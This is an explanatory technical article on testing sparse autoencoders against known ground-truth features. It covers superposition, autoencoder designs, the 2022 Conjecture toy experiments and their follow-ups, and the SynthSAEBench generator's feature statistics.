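# Ground-truth evaluation of sparse dictionaries on toy models and board games

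## What a ground-truth test of a sparse dictionary is

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a neural network. A training procedure takes many snapshots of that state and learns a long list of directions, a few of which add up to each snapshot. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A ground-truth test runs the same procedure in a setting where researchers already know some or all of the right list, then compares the learned list with it. Most of these tests concern one kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers mainly want to use SAEs on large language models, for which no right list exists.

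### Features and superposition

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. If the list has 768 numbers, every input becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space. A feature is a property that the network represents. In the simplest case, it corresponds to one direction in that space, and the further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are active at once, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as a sum of each feature's value times its direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that networks generally work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that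 spread over several interacting subspaces.

In language models, a neuron (a single coordinate of the activation) rarely carries just one feature, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a bit of every active feature that overlaps with it. The interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

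Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it. If two features lie along the perpendicular axes of two neurons, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and do not overlap.

Two dimensions can store three features as long as the features seldom fire together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use three arrows of length one, one per feature, starting from the centre of a plane and 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero (a ReLU) gives the reading for that feature. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the projections onto the arrows A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU removes the negative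 ones, and the reading is exactly right. If A and B are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length one that points directly away from C. The projections are then ½, ½ and −1, so A and B are each read at half their strength. If all three fire equally, the arrows cancel and the activation sits at the centre, as it does when no feature is active, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

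### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding, an old idea in neuroscience and signal processing, represents a signal as a sum of a few directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sparse autoencoder as the same mathematical template applied to activations instead of images or sounds.

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector it reads. Its hidden units are the latents. For an activation $x$, in the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give (with the letters changed slightly), it computes

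$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It gives every latent a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. What remains, $z$, holds the latents' activations. The second line is the decoder, which has one column per latent, the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

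$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. $S(z)$ grows when the code is less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some variants add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. In the original design, $S$ is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations when they are non-negative. That design also fixes the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the columns longer and the activations smaller (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*).

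In the three-arrow example, an ideal SAE would have three latents whose decoder directions lie along the three arrows. Training does not label the latents, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

Two numbers summarise how a trained SAE performs by its own standards. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

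$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Reconstruction quality trades off against sparsity, because a dictionary of a given size reconstructs better when it may use more latents at a time.

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It depends on how large the activations are and not just on how many there are, so it pushes them below the values that would reconstruct best. Several of the later designs try to avoid this, and others change how the latents share out the work:

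- The L1 autoencoder (also called the ReLU or standard autoencoder) sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty to keep the rest few.
- A Gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and penalises only the firing part.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores on each input and zeroes the others. It needs no penalty, and the researcher chooses L0 directly, an advantage that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, emphasise.
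- BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so that k is only an average and one input can use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold takes over.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, below which the latent stays at zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.
- A Matryoshka autoencoder puts its latents in order and trains nested groups of them (a short opening stretch, a longer one, finally all of them) to reconstruct the input on their own. General features then tend to end up early in the order. The selection within each group usually follows BatchTopK.

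### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) states the premise behind all of these designs, which is that if training gets both reconstruction and sparsity right, the learned directions will line up with the features the model really has. This is reasonable, since wrong directions should spoil the reconstruction when only a few latents are allowed per input. But no term in the loss measures whether the directions are the true ones, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats recovery of the underlying structure as a separate endpoint.

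The three arrows show how the two can come apart. Suppose A and B often fire together, each at strength 1. A dictionary that consists of the three true directions needs two latents for such an input, and the L1 penalty counts 2. Add a fourth direction that points away from C. It reconstructs the same input perfectly with one latent, and the penalty counts 1. By every quantity in the loss the four-direction dictionary is better, and its extra latent stands for a pair of features, not for a feature. (One could argue that "A and B together" deserves to be called a feature too. On planted data the experimenter has settled that question in advance, which is much of the appeal.)

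Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent can reconstruct everything perfectly, because it has a latent for every possible activation, but it reveals no structure. A finite dictionary can come close in two dimensions. With a thousand directions spaced evenly around the circle, any activation is within a fifth of a degree of one of them, so the dictionary can reconstruct it almost perfectly at an L0 of 1.

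A sparse dictionary sometimes fails to recover the true features because of the data rather than the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Nobody can check which of these situations holds in a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that without such a list, nobody can find out why an SAE scores badly either. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. They test whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, whether a single latent picks out a concept they chose beforehand, or whether editing a latent changes the model's output as intended. These measures are sensible, but checking them requires dictionaries whose real quality can be computed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder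 Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) observes that this is possible only on synthetic models. Ground-truth tests can therefore check these proxies as well as the dictionaries themselves.

### How much the experimenter knows

Testbeds differ in how much of the answer key exists.

It is complete for planted synthetic data. The experimenter draws a set of directions $d_i$, decides for each sample which features fire and how strongly, and adds up the result:

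$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this sample, zero if it does not fire, and $b$ is a constant. No neural network produces these activations. The experimenter knows every direction and every firing, and can change one property of the data while holding the others still. Researchers have run tests of this sort on sparse autoencoders since 2022. The obvious objection is that features are directions here because somebody made them so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and call their benchmark a lower-bound test: an SAE design that fails where its central assumption holds by construction has little hope on a real model. That argument gives failures more weight than successes.

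In a trained toy model, the experimenter still chooses the features, but the model learns their directions during training. In the standard example, from Elhage and colleagues, the input $x$ is a list of feature values, mostly zero. The model compresses it into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and is trained to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, with each feature's error weighted by its assigned importance. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the narrow layer, so the experimenter can read the true directions from the trained weights. The dictionary receives only $h$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a model of this kind for its autoencoder experiments. The experimenter has to check the columns of $W$ before using them as ground truth, because the model may drop some features, leaving columns of almost zero length, and a dictionary cannot recover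 those features from $h$.

Formal languages and hidden Markov processes provide less ground truth. A formal language is a set of strings that obey exact rules, such as every opening bracket having a matching closing one. A hidden Markov process moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and emits a symbol at each step. Researchers train a network to predict the next symbol. They know the variables behind the text, such as the current nesting depth of the brackets or the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, but not whether the network computes these variables or, if it does, which directions represent them.

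To find out whether a trained network represents a known property, researchers usually fit a linear probe. This is a supervised classifier that learns, from activations and their correct labels, a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts the label. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property is linearly readable. A probe is a natural reference for a dictionary, which is learned without labels. But a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property, because even untrained networks with random weights make many functions of the input linearly readable, as Shi and colleagues remark. A poor score does not show that the property is absent, either. In their example, a single number stores two independent, equally rare on-off features, one of which raises it while the other lowers it. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they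 are, while a readout with a ReLU is wrong only when both features are on.

Board games come closest to natural language among these testbeds. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts contain only moves, but a program can replay them to work out the exact position. Each position determines a set of board-state properties, which are yes-or-no facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these piece-on-square properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. For chess, the researchers added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

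The model may not divide up the position the way the list does. It might have a direction for "a knight of the player to move" where the list has "a white knight", or one direction for a common arrangement of several pieces. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions about what the features should be. A low score can therefore result from a bad dictionary or from a list that doesn't match the model's features.

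### The steps of a test

1. Choose the testbed. If it involves a trained network, check first that the network represents the features in question, from its weights or with probes.
2. Set the statistics of the features, as far as the testbed allows: how many there are for how many dimensions, how often and how strongly each one fires, which tend to fire together, and which fire only when a more general feature does.
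3. Train dictionaries on the activations alone. Their width and L0 are choices that matter. Korznikov and colleagues give their SAEs as many latents as there are planted features, and the correct L0 as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary a quarter the size of the planted one, because they expect SAEs on language models always to be too narrow.
4. Pair latents with known features and score the match. Direction and firing need separate scores, since a latent can point almost the right way and still fire on the wrong inputs.
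5. Compare the scores with what theory allows for such data and with other dictionary designs under the same conditions.
6. Diagnose the latents that are partly right, for example those that merge two features or cover only some of the cases in which a feature is present.
7. Decide what to make of latents that match nothing. On planted data they are errors. In a chess model they may be features that nobody thought to list.
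8. Judge how far the outcome carries over to language models, whose feature statistics nobody knows.

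## The synthetic experiments of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, three researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety lab, tested a sparse autoencoder using most of the steps above and then tried the same analysis on a small language model. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) called their post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report and published it quickly so that others could build on it. They had not been sure that the method would work, and thought it quite possible that an autoencoder would find directions that reconstruct the data well but have little to do with the planted ones.

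### The planted data and the score

The data contain 512 features in 256 dimensions. Each feature's direction is a random point on the unit sphere. On average, five features are active in a sample, each with a random strength between 0 and 1.

To decide which features fire, Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 correlated numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix. They converted each number to a value between 0 and 1 using the normal cumulative distribution function, then shrank the values exponentially along the list so that later features would fire less often. They rescaled the list to an average of 5/512 and used each entry as the probability that its feature fires.

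They meant this recipe to produce features that tend to fire together. A reader objected that it correlates only the probabilities, so once these are fixed, knowing whether feature 1 fires doesn't help predict whether feature 2 does. The authors agreed. So if the probabilities are drawn only once for a whole dataset, no two features fire together more often than chance. The data would lack the kind of pair (A and B in the three-arrow example) that can give a wrong dictionary a lower loss than the true one.

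The autoencoder is of the L1 type and has, in the basic runs, one latent per planted feature. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{h}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j} z_j$$

where $h$ is the number of dimensions, $J$ the number of latents and $\alpha$ the penalty coefficient. The division by $J$ caused trouble later.

For the score, Sharkey and colleagues used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). With $G$ planted directions $d_i$ and decoder directions $w_j$, it is

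$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\max_{j}\,\cos(w_j, d_i)$$

The score is the average, over all planted features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent. It uses the maximum because an autoencoder learns its latents in no particular order. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19. Duplicate latents do not lower the score, a weakness the paper already listed.

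### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 latents, the autoencoder recovered the planted features for any $\alpha$ from about 0.03 to about 0.3.

Without the penalty, a dictionary could reconstruct every sample perfectly and still miss the planted features. The 256 coordinate axes and their 256 opposites, for example, form a dictionary of 512 directions that reconstructs perfectly but has an MMCS no better than chance. The penalty counts against this dictionary because it needs 256 latents per sample, with activations that add up to about 16, while the strengths of the planted features add up to 2.5 on average. Sharkey and colleagues found that when $\alpha$ is too small, the reconstruction error can be low while recovery is poor. When $\alpha$ is too large, too few latents fire, and eventually none do.

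Even inside the good band, the penalty shrinks the activations. A reader of Sharkey's later retrospective gave the example of an autoencoder with a single latent that has to reproduce the number 2, where the loss is the squared error plus the absolute value of the output. The output that minimizes this loss is 1.5. In the toy experiment, the same calculation at $\alpha = 0.3$ gives a shortfall of 0.075 for a feature that fires alone, compared with an average strength of 0.5. This error doesn't affect MMCS, which depends only on angles.

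Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as planted features also recovered nearly all of them, and beyond that the score fell only slowly. A researcher working on a language model could therefore choose a dictionary that was too wide rather than too narrow. Wider dictionaries seemed to need a larger penalty, however, and Sharkey and colleagues concluded that one has to search over width and penalty together.

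That interaction came from the division by $J$. Doubling the number of latents halves the penalty on each unit of activation, so $\alpha$ has to double to compensate. For a dictionary eight times too wide, the band from 0.03 to 0.3 becomes 0.24 to 2.4. A reader guessed the cause from the plots. The authors confirmed it and at first defended the division, saying it kept the penalty from changing wildly relative to the reconstruction error as the dictionary grew. In his retrospective, Sharkey called the division "pretty silly" and wrote that it had made good settings harder to find than necessary.

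### Three signs of success without an answer key

A researcher with a real model can't compute MMCS against the true features. Sharkey and colleagues therefore proposed three quantities that researchers can measure without knowing the true features and that, on the toy data, indicated which settings gave good recovery.

A latent counted as dead if it had not fired in the last 500 training batches. Dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than planted features. They appeared when the dictionary was too wide or the penalty was too strong. Among the dictionaries with no dead latents, the one with the greatest width and strongest penalty had exactly the right width, at $\alpha = 0.177$, well inside the good band.

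As $\alpha$ rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly level for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also has a level stretch before it drops to zero. MMCS was high where the two stretches overlapped, which helped with choosing the penalty but much less with choosing the width.

Agreement between dictionaries can help identify the right width, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Researchers train dictionaries of several widths and compute MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, using the smaller dictionary in place of the planted features. If the smaller one has the right width, both should contain every true feature and agree almost perfectly. If it is too narrow, its latents should be blends of features, or only the most common features, and agree less well. If both are too wide, their surplus latents should differ. The reported agreement peaked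 at the expected width.

Robert Huben (2023), in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, read the same plot differently. The highest agreement he could see was at half the correct width, with $\alpha$ at 0.18. He conjectured that a narrow dictionary learns the most common features individually instead of blending features. Each of its latents would then have a match in the larger dictionary, so agreement would be excellent even with half of the features missing. If he is right, high agreement cannot show that a dictionary contains every feature, though it may show that the shared directions are real.

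### The same plots on a language model

Sharkey and colleagues then trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They applied dictionaries to its MLP activations, the outputs of the 1,024 neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer. The plots looked different from those for the toy data, which suggests that the toy data were not a good stand-in for the model's activations.

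- No latents died, even in a dictionary of 102,400.
- The loss dropped sharply at about 1,024 latents and had a flat region near 32,000, but without the clear peaks of the toy data.
- Agreement between dictionaries never went above about 0.4.

Taken at face value, the first result meant that the layer held more than 100,000 features. The report calculated that this was over 400 times the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. (It is 100 times the 1,024 neurons that the dictionaries were reconstructing.) The report warned that, at such ratios, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model. It included many qualifications about the figure, but Sharkey later regretted publishing it because he felt that many people had read too much into it.

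The authors listed seven possible reasons for the mismatch. The dictionaries might have been too narrow or trained for too short a time. Other reasons concerned the toy data, which had no background noise and only mild superposition. More computing would fix an undertrained dictionary, but it would not fix the most troubling possibility, which was that a language model may have no consistent features of this kind and that a feature might be better described as a spread of directions than as a single one.

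### Objections to the toy data

Several readers wrote that the test was too easy because it had only two features per dimension, while real networks probably pack features much more tightly. Interference between features was indeed small. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in absolute value. When five features are active, the other four typically shift the reading along the fifth by about 0.07, compared with an average strength of 0.5. The authors accepted the point and thought it probably explained much of the mismatch.

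Another reader asked why all features should have the same scale, with strengths between 0 and 1. The authors replied that there was no principled reason and that they should probably vary the scale.

The same reader asked why the authors had placed the features by hand when they could have trained a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues and used the directions it learned. The authors answered that such models spread their features about as far apart as possible, and that random points on a high-dimensional sphere come close to this without the need to train another large matrix. Elsewhere in the discussion they conceded that the hand-made version may be somewhat less natural. Later experimenters have built data that is more realistic in all these respects.

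A reader suggested checking for the opposite error, in which the method reports features that do not exist. The test would run the method on data with clearly few features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clouds. The authors said they would be curious to see the results. The suggestion was a good one because all the planted data in their tests had been built from sparse features.

### The follow-up and the replications

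Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the mismatch in early 2023. In the slides for *Minor sparse coding update*, the toy data had eight features per dimension and frequencies that followed a power law. The language model was tiny, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. The plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike than before. The accompanying post, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), very tentatively put the number of features in the layer at 512 to 1,024, or 8 to 16 per neuron, and estimated that about 600 were easy to label. One latent fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The slides mark six of 31 randomly sampled latents as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things.

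The researchers attributed the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained autoencoders. That is plausible, but they had changed both the toy data and the language model, so the new plots can't show which change mattered. They also stopped using flat regions of the loss as a sign of recovery, partly because full and partial recovery were hard to tell apart that way.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, but in June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs replicated the main result of the toy experiments with their own code, which they published with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They mention further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

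*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* followed two weeks later, using a six-layer model with 128 neurons per MLP layer. It resolved the question of dividing by $J$ by showing that one penalty coefficient worked across a broad range of widths without the division. It also reported the distribution of agreement scores across individual latents, which readers had asked for in December. The scores fell into two groups. Some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, while the rest scored around 0.25 to 0.4, which Huben's simulation showed to be what random directions would score. Most latents had a counterpart when the dictionary had 512 latents. With 2,048, most did not, but the number that did was larger, so the falling average had hidden a growing set of stable directions. The evidence on undertraining was mixed, since agreement kept rising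 with more training, but slowly.

### From the toy result to the two papers of 2023

Sharkey supervised the project that followed, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The paper cites the toy experiment as empirical evidence that an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. Cunningham and colleagues kept the basic design but removed the division by $J$ and used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models.

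The signs from the toy data were of limited use on real data. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to mark a correct penalty, and took this as some evidence that no single correct sparse decomposition exists. In the December 2022 discussion, the Anthropic team had also mentioned seeing clear bends on synthetic data but none so far on real data. Counts of dead latents did help Cunningham and colleagues choose penalties. But in MLP layers many latents died even with no penalty, so dead latents there need not mean that a dictionary is wider than the number of features. The paper judged its dictionaries by machine-written descriptions of the latents and by edits to latents in a simple sentence-completion task, which are proxies that don't measure how well a dictionary recovers the true features.

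Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had been exploring sparse autoencoders as one of several approaches, and in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) they credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on that method. They tried several classic dictionary-learning methods, then settled on an autoencoder similar to Sharkey's because it could handle very large datasets and because they worried that stronger methods might extract features from the activations that the network cannot access. They write that toy models with known features were "crucial to our early progress". For instance, experiments on such models showed that the autoencoder's bias terms, which the 2022 design lacked in its decoder, mattered a good deal.

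Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with about 15 million in the interim report, and found that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. They never found a single satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and relied on a mixture of inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction error and toy models. They also doubted that there was a definite right width, because if features form continuous families, there may be no correct number of features.

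## Setting the statistics of the planted features

Most objections to the 2022 toy data concerned its statistics. Anyone who builds synthetic activations has to choose these statistics, and the choices can determine whether a dictionary succeeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a generator with a separate control for nearly every statistic and one standard configuration for comparing dictionaries.

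### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Each planted feature has a unit direction $d_i$, a firing probability $p_i$, and a strength with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The generator produces each sample in five steps.

1. It draws one Gaussian number per feature, $g_i = \sum_k F_{ik}u_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,v_i$. The $u_k$ are a few random numbers that all features share, $v_i$ is private to the feature, and $\delta_i$ keeps the variance at 1. Features with similar loadings $F_{ik}$ get correlated numbers.
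2. It compares $g_i$ with the threshold $\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The feature fires if $g_i$ is larger, which happens with probability $p_i$ whatever the correlations.
3. It draws a strength for each firing feature, $c_i = \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i)$, with $\epsilon_i$ a fresh Gaussian number. This is a rectified Gaussian.
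4. It applies the hierarchy. Some features form trees, and a child drops to zero unless its parent is active. If several mutually exclusive siblings have fired, the generator keeps one at random. It then multiplies the survivor's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength.
5. It adds everything up: $x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$.

The correlated numbers determine the firings directly, not just the firing probabilities, so features fire together. Step 4 deletes some firings, so the generator samples children more often than their target rate to compensate. It divides a child's probability by its parent's, then multiplies the result by one plus the sum of $p_j/p_{\text{parent}}$ over the competing siblings.

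A small example has two dimensions and four features: a parent, its two mutually exclusive children, and an outsider that belongs to no tree. Each feature has a mean strength of 5. The parent and the outsider each have a loading of 0.5 on a single shared number, which is 1.2 for this sample. The children have a loading of zero.

| | Parent | Child 1 | Child 2 | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target firing rate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
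| Sampling probability | 0.40 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.05 |
| Threshold | 0.253 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 1.645 |
| Gaussian number | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Strength drawn | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| After the parent check | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| After mutual exclusion | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| After scaling by the parent | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

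The outsider's private number is 1.5, which would not have reached its threshold. The shared number lifts the total to 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.866 × 1.5 = 1.90, so it fires along with the parent. The children's sampling probability is 0.10 × 2.5 × 1.25 = 0.3125. (The correction is only approximate. Each child ends up firing on about 10.5% of samples instead of 10%.) With a bias of (0.3, −0.4), the activation is

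$$x = 5.5\,(1,0) + 4.4\,(0,1) + 4.5\,(0.6,0.8) + (0.3,-0.4) = (8.5,\ 7.6)$$

The dictionary is given only the last pair of numbers, while the true strengths are 5.5, 4.4, 0 and 4.5. Even with the bias removed, projecting onto the parent's direction gives 8.2 instead of 5.5, because the outsider's direction overlaps with the parent's.

The standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees of 85. Each tree has a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

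### Number of features and dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues argue that earlier tests, with about two features per dimension, made recovery too easy, so they use 32 per dimension. But this ratio is a poor guide to how crowded the space is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding by finding each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, then averaging over features. The average for their configuration is about 0.15. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, they give the approximation $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, which shows the trend but gives 0.11 for their configuration. Adding a factor of 2 inside the root gives 0.16, which is much closer. In both versions, the number of features enters only through its logarithm, so the number of dimensions matters far more.

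The same calculation gives about 0.36 for Korznikov's 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 0.20 for the 2022 Conjecture data, which has 512 features in 256 dimensions. By this measure, the Conjecture data was more crowded than SynthSAEBench, even though SynthSAEBench has 21 features per dimension.

Interference also depends on how many features are active. When $k$ equally strong features are active in $D$ dimensions, the other $k-1$ typically shift the projection onto any one of them by a fraction $\sqrt{(k-1)/D}$ of its strength. This fraction is about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench and 0.44 in Korznikov's data. If we projected a typical sample of Korznikov's data onto the true feature directions, several dozen absent features would score at least as high as a present one. This hardly ever happens in SynthSAEBench.

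More features can make recovery harder even when crosstalk stays constant. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) raised the number of planted features from 3,072 to 12,288 while keeping 768 dimensions and 60 active features. With equal firing frequencies, the average cosine between TopK latents and their matched features fell from 0.98 to 0.18. The TopK dictionary had to learn four times as many directions from a million samples, with each direction firing a quarter as often. The samples contained enough information, since a method that solves for the best code on each sample instead of using an encoder recovered nearly all the features.

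Experimenters can also push the feature directions apart. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) plant 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and adjust their directions until no two have a cosine above 0.1. They report that raising this cap to 0.2 or 0.5 changes recovery little. But random directions in 768 dimensions would usually satisfy a cap of 0.2 already, so the 0.2 and 0.5 settings probably tested much the same data.

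### How often and how strongly features fire

The simplest choice is to let all features fire equally often, as Elhage and colleagues mostly do in their toy models, so that rarity doesn't make some features harder to find than others. In natural text, however, a few common concepts account for much of the total occurrences. SynthSAEBench therefore uses a Zipfian distribution, in which a feature's firing probability falls as a power of its frequency rank. The exponent is 0.5, and the probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. Korznikov and colleagues run one test with equal probabilities and another with probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.000003 to 0.06.

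Rare features are harder for a dictionary to learn because it sees fewer examples of them and because learning them improves reconstruction less. On Korznikov's log-uniform data, all four SAE designs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. This fits the prediction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that a growing dictionary adds features roughly in order of prevalence. Enough training data fixes the shortage of examples, but learning a rare feature still improves reconstruction less. A standard SynthSAEBench run has 200 million samples, so even a feature at the lower frequency limit fires about 100,000 times. In the most unequal of Choi's large datasets, the rarest feature fires only about 500 times in the pool of a million samples.

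Choi and colleagues conclude that recovery declines as feature frequencies become more unequal. In their smaller TopK dictionaries, the average cosine does drop, from 0.98 at equal frequencies to 0.76 at a Zipf exponent of 1. But with 12,288 features it rises from 0.18 to 0.36, presumably because some features now fire often enough to be learned. At an exponent of 1, their formula also assigns the six most frequent features a probability above 1. They cut these probabilities to 1, so the six features fire on every sample and the average number of active features falls from 60 to about 50.

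The distribution of strengths mainly affects whether a dictionary can detect a firing. The uniform strengths in the Conjecture data include some that are too weak to stand out from crosstalk. Korznikov and Choi use log-normal strengths, which make firings easier to detect. In Choi's data, 95% of strengths lie between 0.6 and 1.6. Tang and colleagues use an exponential distribution shifted upwards, which guarantees a minimum strength but allows occasional very strong firings.

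In SynthSAEBench, the mean firing strength falls from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest. The standard deviation varies by feature but is typically around 0.5. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation as high as 10, the learned directions improved, but the latents became worse at firing on the right samples. They attribute this to very strong firings making a direction stand out, while the many weak ones look like interference.

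### Which features fire together

Independent firing is the easy case, because sharing a latent between two features then brings little benefit. In SynthSAEBench, 25 shared random numbers produce the correlations, with loadings of about 0.1. The resulting correlation between two features' Gaussian numbers is typically only 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire on 1% of samples, a correlation of +0.05 makes them fire together about 1.4 times as often as chance would predict. With correlations this weak, it is unsurprising that changing the number of shared random numbers had almost no effect. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs and slightly worsened the latents' firing, as expected if latents blend features that often occur together.

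*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a simpler method that creates much stronger dependence between features. All the active features in a sample come from one randomly chosen group, so features in different groups never fire together, somewhat as if every text had exactly one topic.

The trees in SynthSAEBench also create strong dependence, since a child never fires without its parent. A dictionary can use one fewer active latent by giving the child a latent that points along the sum of both directions. Scaling the child by its parent slightly increases the incentive to do this, because the two strengths rise and fall together and their sum keeps a steadier direction. Mutual exclusion creates negative dependence between siblings by preventing them from firing together. For example, "dog" and "bird" may both imply "animal", but one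 entity cannot be both. Mutual exclusion also limits each tree to one active feature per level.

The generator assigns features to trees in order of frequency, roots first. The 4,096 most frequent features therefore all belong to trees, and the features outside the trees are the rarest. A dictionary that learns only the most frequent features is tested almost entirely on hierarchical ones.

### Noise and bias

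None of the five datasets compared below has a separate noise term. When a dictionary cannot hold all the features, the ones it leaves out act as background noise. Unlike random noise, these features have fixed directions, so a dictionary may still fit some of them.

The bias in SynthSAEBench has length 0.5, while a typical activation has length 28. Because feature strengths are never negative, the features also shift the average activation. A feature that fires on 40% of samples at strength 5 adds 2 to the average along its own direction, four times the length of the bias. The average is still small compared with the variation between samples.

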